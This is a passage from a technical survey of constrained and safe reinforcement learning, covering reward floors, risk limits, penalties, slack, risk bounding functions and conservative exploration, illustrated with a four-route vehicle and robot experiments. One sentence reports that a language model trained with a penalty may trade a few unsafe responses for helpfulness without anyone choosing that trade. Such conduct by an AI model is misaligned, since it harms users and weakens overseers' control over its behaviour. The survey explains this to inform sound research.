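For the standing humanoid, requiring a minimum reward cut the control cost by 80% compared with using the original reward, without reducing the reward. The robot learned to stand with its legs closer together, which takes less effort. In the walking task, the robot saved effort by slowing down until its reward was close to the minimum, which cut the control cost by 27% but also lowered the reward by about 9%.

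*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a corresponding result for a limit on harm. The best policy causes exactly as much harm as the limit allows, because if it caused less, another policy could earn more reward by causing the remaining permitted harm. With a minimum reward, the agent gives up any reward above the minimum that it can trade for lower risk. The standing humanoid kept its extra reward, presumably because giving it up would not have reduced the risk.

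Two of the three rewards in the "Floor of 0.9" column are below 0.9. They include the start of each run, when the robot is still getting into position. Over the second half of the run, the walking humanoid averaged 0.903. The floor held once the robot was moving steadily, but not over the whole run, which would matter to someone who needed the total reward to meet it.

The four-legged robot, a simulated Minitaur, had to cross rough ground at a minimum speed while using as little power as possible. For comparison, Bohez and colleagues trained it with fixed penalties on power and gave no reward for speed above the minimum. Under the heaviest penalty it stood still whatever the required speed, and under lighter ones it usually walked faster than necessary. With a minimum of 0.5 metres per second, the robot walked at 0.55 using 143 watts when trained with the learned multiplier, and at 0.63 using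 251 watts with the best fixed penalty. With a minimum of 0.3, it walked at 0.34 using 90 watts with the learned multiplier, and at 0.36 using 155 watts with the best fixed penalty.

But with a minimum reward of 0.1, the learned multiplier led to a power use of 127 watts, more than with a minimum of 0.3. Every policy that meets the higher minimum also meets the lower one, so lowering the minimum cannot raise the lowest achievable power use, and the learner had missed a better policy. If the learner were minimising a vehicle's risk instead of power use, the same error would leave the vehicle less safe than it could be. Comparing the results for neighbouring minimum rewards would be an easy way to notice the error.

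Bohez and colleagues also trained a single policy that takes the required speed as an input, with speeds drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. Such a policy lets the user try several floors without retraining. It kept close to the required speeds, but at 0.5 it used 361 watts, compared with 143 for a policy trained only for that speed. This is probably because different speeds call for different gaits, while this policy mainly changed the length of its stride. When the required speed was 0.6, outside the training range, the policy reached only 0.56 and used 774 watts, because the longer strides made the robot's legs collide. Nothing enforces the floor after training, so if the user sets it too high, the policy may miss it and also use a lot of power.

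### Later methods

Current work uses both constraints and penalties. *LoComposition* (2026), a method for training four-legged robots, still subtracts a power penalty from the reward for keeping to a set speed. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises reward within a power budget, again with a learned multiplier. Problem B appears outside robotics in *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where an agent chooses between numerical solvers to minimise computation, subject to a limit on errors above a set tolerance. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets the reward to zero and states a robot's whole task as constraints, which is close to problem C.

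Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, use neither a penalty weight nor a minimum reward. They show how sensitive behaviour can be to a fixed weight. With a weight of 0.01 on energy, a simulated dog ran, but with 0.1 it crawled, although 0.1 worked well when the task was to walk. Their method, PEGrad, computes two directions in which to change the policy's parameters, one that improves reward and one that saves energy. It then removes the part of the energy direction that lies along the reward direction. A small step in the remaining direction saves energy and, to a first approximation, leaves the reward unchanged. Across two sets of simulated tasks, policies trained with PEGrad used 64% less energy than policies trained on reward alone, with comparable performance. Peri and colleagues also describe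 earlier work by Mahankali and colleagues, which takes the minimum reward from a second policy trained on the task alone.

PEGrad suits a user who wants the maximum attainable reward with the least risk possible at that reward. It has no setting for accepting less reward. The vehicle can earn its maximum of 10 only by taking Short, so a method that never gives up reward would leave the risk at 0.10.

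### Slack on the best attainable reward

A user who will accept less than the maximum reward may not know what that maximum is. The user can then set the floor relative to it, as J\* − s, where J\* is the highest expected reward of any policy and s is the slack. For the vehicle, J\* is 10, so a slack of 3 gives the floor of 7. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller willing to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. Slack of this kind goes back to *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, in which an agent optimises several objectives in order of importance.

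*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) uses slack to reduce harm that the agent's designers overlooked. In one example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model of the task doesn't include rugs. The robot first learns from human feedback or exploration which actions do harm. It then minimises the expected harm among the policies within the slack.

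They also show how to compute the smallest slack that avoids all such harm. The agent finds the best policy, disables every harmful action, finds the best policy again, and takes the difference between the two expected rewards. If it can't complete the task without the harmful actions, the harm is unavoidable and the user has to choose a slack. In one of their test problems, a car crosses a grid at a cost of 1 per square at high speed and 2 at low speed, and splashes water if it drives through a puddle at high speed. Suppose the best route has 20 squares, three of them puddles, and no detour is better than slowing down. The total cost is 20 if the car drives fast throughout and 23 if it slows down for the puddles, so the slack is 3, or 15% of the best cost. In the tests of a longer paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), the computed slack was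 typically within 15%, and allowing only part of that slack tended to leave more harm.

Saisubramanian and colleagues note that their method uses up the slack even when this reduces harm only slightly. In their example, the method gives up half of the best reward to avoid all harm, although giving up a quarter would leave an expected penalty of 3. This is the counterpart of the shortcut problem under a risk limit, except that the method wastes reward instead of safety. Wasting reward is the better error if failure means a death, but perhaps the worse one if failure means a dirty rug.

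Slack problems can be solved exactly with the tools for constrained MDPs. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), Miura, Wray and Zilberstein first minimise the main cost, then minimise the second cost while letting the main cost exceed its minimum by at most the slack. In their smallest example, one route has a main cost of 0 and a second cost of 1, and the other has a main cost of 1 and a second cost of 0. With a slack of 0.3, a deterministic agent must take the first route, but a randomising agent can take the other route with probability 0.3, which lowers the expected second cost from 1 to 0.7.

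An older shortcut divides the slack among the states and forbids any action that loses more than the local share. Miura and colleagues warn that its policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. The local share is (1 − γ) times the slack, so with γ = 0.95 and a slack of 3 it is 0.15. The agent can then never take a detour that loses 1, even though the total slack allows three.

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends slack to teams of agents whose combined actions do harm. Some problems need almost no slack. *Follow the STARs* (2025) adds a shield, a component that steers an agent's choice of actions, to a policy that already maximises reward. Under certain assumptions, the shielded policy satisfies a formal specification of correct behaviour with probability 1 and loses at most a small amount ε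 of reward.

### When the floor compels risk

With a minimum expected reward of 9, the vehicle's safest policy takes Short three times out of four and has a risk of 0.08. With a minimum of 10, the safest policy always takes Short, and the vehicle ends up in a ditch one time in ten. Both policies solve problem B because they have the lowest risk that the minimum allows, but that risk may still be unacceptable.

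Setting the floor through slack hides this problem, because the planner can return a dangerous policy without any warning. With a slack of 1, for example, the vehicle's floor is 9, and the planner returns the policy with a risk of 0.08. Miura and colleagues count it as an advantage that, under their assumptions, a slack problem always has a solution, while an ordinary constrained problem may have none if its constraint is too tight.

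Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid the difficulty by considering only harm that is "not safety-critical" and does not stop the agent from completing its task. This excludes crashes, which are safety-critical and do stop the agent. The task also does not always deserve priority over safety. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) let the order of a car's objectives depend on its location. The car puts travel time first on a highway and pedestrian safety first in a busy part of a city. A minimum speed chosen for the highway would therefore be a poor requirement in the city.

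The claim that users know their floor also needs qualifying. It is convincing when an outside need sets the floor, such as the quantity of medicine a clinic requires. But the floor is often a preference, and people might change it if they knew how much risk it added. Raising the vehicle's floor from 6 to 6.5 adds 8% to the reward but raises the minimum risk by 50%, from 0.02 to 0.03. Someone who asked for 6.5 without seeing these figures might well settle for 6 after seeing them.

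Adding a risk limit δ addresses this and turns the problem into C. One can still solve B first and compare the minimum risk with δ. If δ = 0.05, a reward floor of 7 is feasible because its minimum risk is 0.04, and the vehicle can leave the remaining 0.01 unused rather than take more risk for reward above the floor. The highest feasible floor is 7.5. No policy meets both constraints with a floor of 9, so someone has to lower the floor, accept more risk or leave the vehicle parked.

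## Trade reward against risk at a stated rate

A fixed risk limit allows the same chance of failure however much reward a mission offers, and a fixed reward floor requires the same reward however dangerous it is to earn. Ayton and Williams imagine an underwater vehicle collecting samples in the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. Under a low fixed risk limit, the vehicle stays far from every obstacle, even if the most interesting samples lie next to one, while under a high limit it goes close to obstacles for samples that are barely better than those elsewhere. Ayton and Williams argue that mission designers accept more risk for much more reward, but that this willingness shrinks as the reward grows, so few would run a much larger risk to improve slightly on an already good mission.

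The simplest way to trade expected reward against failure probability is a penalty. The agent maximises J(π) − Mρ(π), where the penalty coefficient M is the amount of reward that offsets one certain failure. With M = 100, a policy has to earn one more unit of reward to justify each extra percentage point of risk. The designer subtracts M from the reward whenever the agent enters a failure state, which gives an ordinary MDP without constraints that standard methods can solve. If rewards are discounted, however, the penalty for a late failure is worth less than M.

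Geibel and Wysotzki solved such problems repeatedly with different penalties to meet a risk limit. They maximised ξJ(π) − ρ(π), which selects the same policies as a penalty of M = 1/ξ, so raising ξ lowers M. In their grid world, where reaching a goal is worth 1, they stopped at ξ = 0.64, which gives an M of about 1.56.

In the feed tank task, the agent had to keep the tank's level within a set range with probability 0.9. Its total squared deviation from the target outflow averaged 0.020, compared with 0.048 for an earlier method by Li and colleagues. But the agent could react to the level during the run, whereas the earlier method fixed all outflows in advance. A learner without this feedback had a deviation of 0.062.

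### The four plans under a penalty

For the vehicle with four plans, the scores J − Mρ at several values of M are:

| Plan | M = 20 | M = 50 | M = 100 | M = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 5.6 | 5 | 4 | −2 |
| Middle | 6.1 | 4.75 | 2.5 | −11 |
| Short | 8 | 5 | 0 | −30 |

Short is best for every M below 50, Long is best between 50 and 300, and Stay is best above 300. Middle is never best, because it beats Long only if M is below 40 and beats Short only if M is above about 54.5.

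This matters if the vehicle has a risk limit of 0.05 and may not randomise. Middle is then the correct answer to problem A, and no penalty selects it. If the vehicle may randomise, the correct answer is a mixture of Long and Short. A penalty of exactly 50 gives that mixture the highest score, but Long, Short and every other mixture of the two tie with it, so the penalty alone does not determine how often the vehicle should take each route.

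Undurti and How (2010), in *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*, found that large penalties did not lead to good solutions even in a relatively simple planning problem. Ayton and Williams credit them with showing that for some problems no penalty M gives the optimal policy, and add their own example. An agent chooses once among three actions, and its risk may be at most 0.004 times its expected reward. The second action is the best one allowed, but no M gives it the highest score. The third action, which breaks the limit, scores highest for every M below 125, and the first scores highest for every M above 125. At 125 the first and third tie.

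The same jump can occur when the choices are continuous. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on training neural networks, gives the example of minimising cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, with sin(x) kept at or below a limit less than 1. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. Minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead gives π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 for every c above 1, which uses none of the allowance.

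Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the optimal policy. They solve this by adjusting the weights while the agent acts and having it choose actions based on the current weights. With a risk limit of 0.05, the vehicle would alternate between Long and Short, much as it did while learning under a reward floor, and over many trips it would take them in the optimal proportions.

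### Finding the coefficient

Even when a suitable M exists, finding it can take many attempts. M depends on the units of reward, so if the vehicle's owner doubled every reward, the thresholds of 50 and 300 would become 100 and 600.

Ramirez and colleagues show how much training this search can take, using a neural network that had to keep at most half of its parameters. They started with one penalty that was too weak and one that was too strong, and a search by repeated halving needed seven full training runs. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. A weight that adjusts itself during training reached 70% with 15 of 20 step sizes, and the classifier's accuracy was 84%, compared with 74%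 for the penalty that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty, so the test shows only that a fixed penalty is hard to tune.

They also object that a penalty makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Raising a risk limit from 0.01 to 0.02 is a visible decision, while halving M can look like routine tuning. Their example is a language model required to produce no unsafe responses. Training with a penalty may lead it to produce a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, although nobody explicitly chose that trade.

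Adjusting the weight automatically also has problems. In the cosine example, the plain method never settles and needs a correction that damps the changes in the weight. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) describes a related difficulty in tree search, where a search with a single trade-off rate spends its time on policies that are too cautious or too risky unless the rate quickly approaches the right value. The paper's algorithm instead estimates the whole frontier of reward and cost at every node of the tree, then mixes the two frontier points whose costs are closest to the limit on either side. For the vehicle with δ = 0.05, these points are Long and Short, and the mixture is the same as in the linear programme.

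Some researchers avoid the search by setting the penalty high enough to dominate reward. *ROSARL* (2023) derives the smallest penalty on unsafe states that makes every optimal policy minimise the probability of reaching them. For the vehicle, that penalty is just above 300, which makes Stay optimal. The approach therefore suits tasks where several policies share the lowest risk and can be ranked by reward, or where finishing the task is the safest course.

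*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats the case where some action always keeps the agent safe and every action has a certain outcome. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, and that the agent then receives −C at every step for ever. If the reward per step lies between R_min and R_max, the unsafe action earns at most [R_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ). Staying safe earns at least R_min/(1 − γ). Comparing the two shows that safe actions are always better if

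C > (R_max − R_min)/γᴴ − R_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, a penalty as small as C = 0.11 is enough to rule out failure altogether, but only if some policy can always avoid it.

### When the price of failure is known

These criticisms can be answered when failure has a known price. Suppose that a vehicle in a ditch harms nobody and its owner only has to pay for a recovery truck, at a price equal to 40 units of reward. M is then that price and needs no tuning. Short has a net value of 6, while Long and Middle have 5.2 each. A risk limit of 0.05 would make the owner worse off, because the best mixture within it has a net value of 7.5 − 2 = 5.5. The owner would also lose nothing by never choosing Middle, since some other plan has a higher net value at any price of failure.

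The failure of penalties to select Middle is therefore a defect only for someone with a real limit to meet. Ramirez and colleagues similarly recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. But many failures have no agreed price. Owners can look up the cost of a truck but not the value of a life, and a price invented to set M is no better justified than an invented risk limit. A constant M also subtracts the same amount for each percentage point of risk whatever the reward, so it cannot express the shrinking tolerance that Ayton and Williams describe.

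### A limit that rises with reward

Ayton and Williams keep a constraint on risk but let it depend on reward. The user supplies a risk bounding function Δ, which gives the largest acceptable risk for every expected reward, and the problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to ρ(π) ≤ Δ(J(π)).

The function must be nondecreasing, so that more reward never lowers the limit. It must also be concave, so each additional unit of reward raises the limit by no more than the previous one. If the function is constant, the problem reduces to problem A.

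Suppose the vehicle's risk may be at most 0.007 times its expected reward:

| Plan | Risk | Limit | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Long | 0.02 | 0.042 | yes |
| Middle | 0.045 | 0.049 | yes |
| Short | 0.10 | 0.07 | no |

If the vehicle is not allowed to randomise, it takes Middle, a plan it would not choose under any penalty. With randomisation, it can take Short with probability 0.42 and Long otherwise, for a reward of about 7.7 and a risk of 0.054.

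The function also sets a minimum expected reward that rises with risk. Middle needs at least 0.045/0.007, or about 6.4, and Short would need about 14.3. The minimum is zero for a policy with no risk, so Stay remains available, as it does under a fixed risk limit. Someone who needs the load delivered still has to add a fixed minimum reward.

The rising limit also helps with the shortcut that earns 6.01 instead of Long's 6 but has a risk of 0.05. Its limit is about 0.042, so the vehicle is not allowed to take it. But if the shortcut's risk were 0.042, the vehicle would take it, more than doubling Long's risk for 0.01 more reward. This happens because the function compares total risk with total reward, while the intuition behind it is about extra risk for extra reward. A large reward that the vehicle could have earned safely therefore raises the risk it may take for a tiny addition.

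### A condition on each history

Such problems are hard to solve because both sides of the constraint depend on the whole policy. A higher reward in one branch allows more risk in another, unrelated branch. Ayton and Williams avoid this with a condition that a planner can check for one history at a time.

Take a history h of n actions, and let qₜ be the probability that the action at step t leads straight to failure. The probability of surviving all these actions is

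S(h) = (1 − q₀)(1 − q₁)…(1 − qₙ₋₁).

The sequence execution risk of a history h, written ser(h), is 0 if h contains a failure and (1 − S(h))/S(h) otherwise. Because failed histories count as 0, an early failure with little reward does not rule out a policy that takes a risk at the start to reach a large reward later. Dividing by S(h) makes up for those zeros, so the average of ser over all histories equals the policy's risk.

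For example, suppose an agent's first action fails with probability 0.1. If it survives, it reaches easy or hard ground with equal probability. It cannot fail on easy ground, but on hard ground its next action fails with probability 0.2. The risk is 0.1 + 0.45 · 0.2 = 0.19. The successful history over easy ground has probability 0.45 and ser = 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. The successful history over hard ground has probability 0.36 and ser = 0.28/0.72 = 0.389. The probability-weighted sum of these ser values is 0.45 · 0.111 + 0.36 · 0.389 = 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.19, which equals the risk.

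Ayton and Williams prove the general statement by induction, but it can also be shown directly. Let p(h) be the probability of a successful history h. Then p(h)/S(h) is the probability that h would have if no action could fail, so these probabilities add up to 1. Since ser(h) = 1/S(h) − 1, the average of ser is 1 minus the total probability of success, which is the risk.

The theorem then takes one line. Let f be any function of histories whose average is at most J(π). If every history h that the policy can produce satisfies ser(h) ≤ Δ(f(h)), then

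ρ(π) = E[ser(h)] ≤ E[Δ(f(h))] ≤ Δ(E[f(h)]) ≤ Δ(J(π)).

The equality is the result just shown, and the first inequality is the condition on each history. The second is Jensen's inequality (the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average). The last follows because the average of f is at most J(π) and Δ never decreases. The proof therefore needs both requirements on Δ, which also describe sensible preferences.

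The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an average can stay within a limit that some of its terms exceed. With a constant limit of 0.25, the policy in the example is acceptable because its risk is 0.19, but it fails the condition because the history over hard ground has a ser of 0.389. Checking histories separately may therefore rule out the best acceptable policy.

The choice of f affects how many good policies the condition rejects. If f is the reward actually collected along the history, one unlucky and improbable outcome can rule out an action. The vehicle's Middle plan has a ser of 0.045/0.955 = 0.0471, so a single possible run that avoided the ditch but earned less than 6.73 would rule it out. Ayton and Williams instead add up the expected reward of each action in the history, which averages over good and bad luck. Middle then counts as earning 7, which gives it a limit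 of 0.049, so it passes.

### Vulcan's results

The Vulcan algorithm samples histories as other tree searches do, returning most often to the actions that have produced the most reward. When a complete history breaks the condition, Vulcan deletes that history's last action and continues the search without it. Before returning a policy, it checks the immediate outcomes it has not yet sampled. An exhaustive version, VulcanFS, searches every history and finds the policy Vulcan converges to. Both return only deterministic policies.

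Ayton and Williams first tested them on a game with three slot machines whose odds the player has to learn. Each play carries a 0.0005 to 0.0015 risk of ending the game, and the player can stop at any time and collect 0.25 for each remaining action. When the risk was limited to 0.002 times the reward, VulcanFS earned at most 3.3% less than the best deterministic policy in games of two to eight actions. In four-action games with other limits, when VulcanFS earned less than that policy, the gap averaged 4.5% and sometimes exceeded 6%.

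In games of six actions, VulcanFS was 600 times faster than an integer programme, which finds the best deterministic policy exactly. It was over 50 times faster than a linear programme that allowed randomised policies and merged identical states. With nine actions, VulcanFS took about 18 minutes, while neither programme finished within two hours. After one minute, Vulcan's reward was on average within 0.08% of that of VulcanFS.

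Vulcan's advantage over heuristic search was smaller and depended on problem size. RAO, the heuristic search algorithm of Santana and colleagues, was about twice as fast as Vulcan in games of up to seven actions. With ten actions and a fixed limit of 0.0125, RAO took 3,516 seconds to find the best deterministic policy. Vulcan needed 310 seconds to return a complete policy every time, and its policies earned 1.2% less reward on average. With less time, Vulcan's policies sometimes lacked instructions for situations that could arise, and it could overestimate their reward because it had not yet found the outcomes that break the limit.

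In the largest test, a vehicle moves across a grid, measuring an unknown field and trying to collect high readings without hitting obstacles. It makes nine moves, each with eight directions and four possible readings, which gives 32⁹ (about 3.5 × 10¹³) histories. Vulcan returned a policy after three minutes. The risk bounding function was Δ(x) = (1 − e^(−0.4x))(0.015 + 0.001x), which allows a risk of about 0.5% for a reward of 1 and about 2.5% for a reward of 10. The vehicle went through a narrow gap between two obstacles when its readings indicated enough reward, and usually turned away when they were low.

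Nobody knows how far this policy is from the best one, because the problem is too large to solve exactly and the theorem covers only the histories that Vulcan examined. One published run also shows the weakness of comparing totals, since high readings early on raised the limit enough for the vehicle to pass through the gap, where it found little. Ayton, Williams and Camilli (2019) later used real seabed maps with simulated measurements in *Measurement Maximizing Adaptive Sampling with Risk Bounding Functions*, and checked by repeated simulation that the failure probabilities stayed within their bounds.

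### Reward per unit of risk

A penalty coefficient, a risk limit and a reward floor all require someone to choose a number. Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2019), in *Explicit-risk-aware Path Planning with Reward Maximization*, try to avoid this by maximising the ratio of reward to risk. Their drone gives the operator of another robot a better view of that robot's work, for example in dismantling the Fukushima nuclear plant. They see no clear way to weigh a better view against the loss of a drone. Their "risk" is an index between 0 and 1 rather than a probability of failure. It combines dangers at each position, such as nearby obstacles, with dangers of the whole path, such as its number of turns.

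Finding the path with the best ratio is computationally hard. A grid of 16 cells has 440 possible paths, and one of 25 cells has more than ten thousand. Xiao and colleagues therefore compute a low-risk path to each position, then choose the one with the best ratio. In a demonstration with a real drone, the best viewpoint lay between two obstacles, and the planner chose a worse one that was easier to reach.

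The ratio of reward to risk ignores scale. For the vehicle, Long earns 300 units of reward per unit of risk, Middle about 156 and Short 100. But a trip to the end of the drive that earns 0.01 at a risk of 0.00001 has a higher ratio than all three, at 1,000. A vehicle that takes Long one day in a hundred and otherwise stays parked has the same ratio as one that takes Long every day. Maximising the ratio can therefore again produce a vehicle that delivers almost nothing. Preventing this requires a reward floor, which is one of the numbers the ratio was meant to make unnecessary.

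Ratios work better as constraints. Limiting the failure probability to 0.007 times the reward is the same as requiring a ratio of reward to failure probability of at least about 143. Long, Middle and the trip to the end of the drive all meet this requirement. Ayton and Williams maximise reward among the policies that meet it, so the vehicle takes Middle.

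## Match a reference policy

Someone who already has a working system can take both thresholds from it. A new policy must then have at least the current policy's expected reward and at most its failure probability. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) describes the assumption that the thresholds are known in advance as the major limitation of constrained MDPs. With a reference policy, one only has to argue that the new policy should be no worse than the current one, not that a 4.5% chance of ending in a ditch is acceptable in itself.

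Taking both thresholds from a reference policy also guarantees that the problem is feasible, because the reference policy meets them. No policy for the vehicle satisfies a minimum expected reward of 9 and a maximum failure probability of 0.05, but if the thresholds are copied from one of its plans, at least that plan satisfies them. Both thresholds can be estimated from the reference policy's past runs, although the estimate is less reliable for rare failures than for reward.

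Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) explain in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* why a developer would want such a guarantee before changing a policy. Companies often install the same policy on many devices that they cannot update quickly, and in crop management or clinical tests the results of a change may take years to appear. A bad update could therefore do harm for a long time. In this literature, "safe" usually means "no worse than the reference", which limits the probability of failure only if failure is one of the things compared.

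If the vehicle currently always takes Middle, it can switch to a mixture of Long and Short that is safer, earns more, or both. If it currently takes Long, no other policy qualifies, because Long is on the frontier and any change would lower the expected reward or raise the failure probability.

### Four forms of the floor

Let π_ref be the reference policy and πₖ the policy that a learner follows in episode k. Researchers use four kinds of reward floor:

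- **Equal:** J(π) ≥ J(π_ref)
- **Fractional:** J(π) ≥ (1 − α)J(π_ref), with α between 0 and 1
- **Cumulative:** J(π₁) + … + J(πₖ) ≥ (1 − α)kJ(π_ref) after every episode k
- **Episode-wise:** J(πₖ) ≥ (1 − α)J(π_ref) in every episode k

With Middle as the reference and α = 0.1, the equal floor is 7 and the fractional floor is 6.3. The fractional floor only makes sense if rewards are positive. If the reference earned −20, the floor would be 90% of that, or −18, which is stricter than matching the reference.

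The cumulative and episode-wise floors apply while the agent is still learning. Under the cumulative floor, the vehicle can take Middle 90 times and then make ten trips that earn nothing, because the total of 630 averages exactly 6.3 per trip. The episode-wise floor rules this out, but the vehicle can still choose a worthless route with probability 0.1 on every trip, since 0.9 · 7 = 6.3. It can therefore still average ten worthless trips per 100.

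### Saving up for exploration

A learner has to try unfamiliar actions to find out whether they are better, and some of them will be worse. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* uses the cumulative floor to limit what these trials cost. In the version with fixed-length episodes, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. From the data collected so far, it works out a range of plausible values for every reward and transition probability.
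2. It finds the optimistic policy, which would earn the most if the uncertain values were as favourable as the data allow.
3. It computes the lowest plausible reward of that policy and of the policies it has already tried.
4. If the floor would hold even at these low values, it follows the optimistic policy for one episode. Otherwise it follows the reference.

Each episode under the reference policy adds αJ(π_ref) to a budget, and exploration draws on it. For the vehicle, each trip on Middle adds 0.7. If a new route's reward is known only to be nonnegative, the vehicle counts it as 0, so trying the route uses 6.3 of the budget and the vehicle must first take Middle nine times. Once there is enough data to be confident that the route yields at least 6.3, further trips use none of the budget.

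The paper sets the floor on the expected total reward of the sequence of policies that the agent has actually followed. It is impossible to guarantee a floor on the rewards actually received, because even the best policy can yield low rewards by chance. A floor on each policy's long-run average reward would be too weak, because a policy may earn much less than that average in the period after the agent switches to it.

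In a task without separate episodes, returning to the reference policy may not rebuild the budget immediately. For example, a shop that tried large orders still has a full warehouse when it returns to its normal ordering rule. The algorithm has to allow for this before it explores.

The conservative learner guarantees that, with high probability, the floor holds at every step. Its regret is the total reward lost compared with following the best policy from the start. The bound on this regret grows with the square root of the number of steps T, as it does for an ordinary optimistic learner. When episodes have a fixed length, the number of episodes spent on the reference policy grows only with the logarithm of T.

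For tasks without episodes, the proof assumes that every policy eventually visits every state. A failure state that the agent can never leave violates this assumption, so the result does not cover a vehicle that may be destroyed. The version with episodes avoids this problem because the task restarts after each episode.

The paper tests the method on a shop that can store six items and decides each month how many to order. The best policy earns 0.603 per month on average, and the reference policy earns 0.565. Over 100 repetitions, the conservative learner never fell below the floor, whatever the value of α. The ordinary learner often fell below it during the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps, especially when α was small, but it found good policies sooner.

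*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to continuous states and actions. Its algorithm estimates a new policy's reward from earlier runs, without a model of the transitions. The analysis excludes references that are optimal. With such a reference and a small α, the algorithm almost certainly never explores. This loses no reward, but the user does not learn that the reference was optimal.

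### A floor in every episode

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* presents StepMix, an algorithm that does not rely on a saved budget. StepMix considers policies that follow the reference for the first few steps of an episode and the optimistic policy afterwards. It computes a lower bound on the reward of each and looks for the earliest switch whose lower bound still meets the floor. Suppose the floor is 6.3 and the lower bound is 6.8 when the agent switches after three steps and 5.8 when it switches after two. StepMix then mixes these two policies equally, which brings the bound to exactly 6.3. A simpler variant, EpsMix, chooses between the reference and the optimistic policy at random before each episode.

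Let H be the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. Let Δ be the amount by which the reference falls short of the best policy, and κ the distance from the reference's reward down to the floor. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret of StepMix is at most of the order of

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ(1/κ² + S/κ).

Only the first term grows with the number of episodes K, and it is the same as for the best unconstrained learners. The floor adds a term that does not depend on K but increases steeply as κ shrinks. Setting the floor equal to the reference policy's expected reward would make κ zero and the bound infinite, because an agent that may never do worse than the reference cannot try anything uncertain. Online methods therefore set the floor at a fraction of that reward. Earlier algorithms for general constraints, such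 as DOPE, have bounds in which 1/κ multiplies the term that grows with K, so a tight floor slows their learning throughout. In a small test, DOPE moved away from the reference policy earlier than StepMix but lost more reward overall.

The paper argues that an episode-wise floor is more practical because it can ensure, for example, that a robot suffers no damage while learning to walk. But a floor on expected reward cannot ensure this, because a policy can meet the floor on average and still damage the robot in some episodes. EpsMix may also draw a policy whose own expected reward is below the floor.

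A reward floor also doesn't keep a policy as safe as the reference. A vehicle that starts from Middle and learns under either floor will eventually settle on Short, which earns more reward but has more than twice the risk. To prevent this, the designer also has to compare the policy's risk with the reference's.

### Learning from recorded runs

A hospital cannot let an algorithm experiment on patients, but it has records of past treatment. The task is then to find a better policy from these fixed data and show that it is better before anyone uses it.

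Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, estimate the reward of a new policy by importance sampling. They multiply the reward of each recorded run by how much more likely the new policy was to take the same actions:

weight = product over all steps of π(aₜ | sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ | sₜ).

On average, the weighted rewards equal the new policy's expected reward. But suppose the reference turned left or right with equal probability at each of ten junctions, and the new policy always turns left. A run with ten left turns gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and every other run gets 0, so only about one run in a thousand provides any evidence about the new policy's reward. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data such methods need can grow exponentially with the length of a run.

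Thomas and colleagues therefore compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's reward and accept the policy only if this bound is above the floor. They use a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. If they tested two candidates on the same data, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance of accepting a bad one could reach 10%. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the reference stays in use.

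In a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the strictest bound needed 900 recorded runs to produce an improvement, or 400 with a better way of choosing the candidate policy. A bootstrap bound, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, produced improvements with as few as 50 runs. Its error rate can in principle exceed the permitted 5%, but no method in these tests wrongly accepted a policy more than 0.6% of the time.

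Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee. The original paper stated that the chance of at least one error over k rounds is at most 2δ, where δ is the permitted chance of error in each round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so a company that updates its policy every month would need a much smaller δ.

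*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) gives a more recent method that lets a learner change only part of the reference policy. When the learner is unsure which of two actions to choose, it abstains and uses the reference's choice. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method returned a policy worse than the reference at most 5% of the time.

### Copying the reference where data are thin

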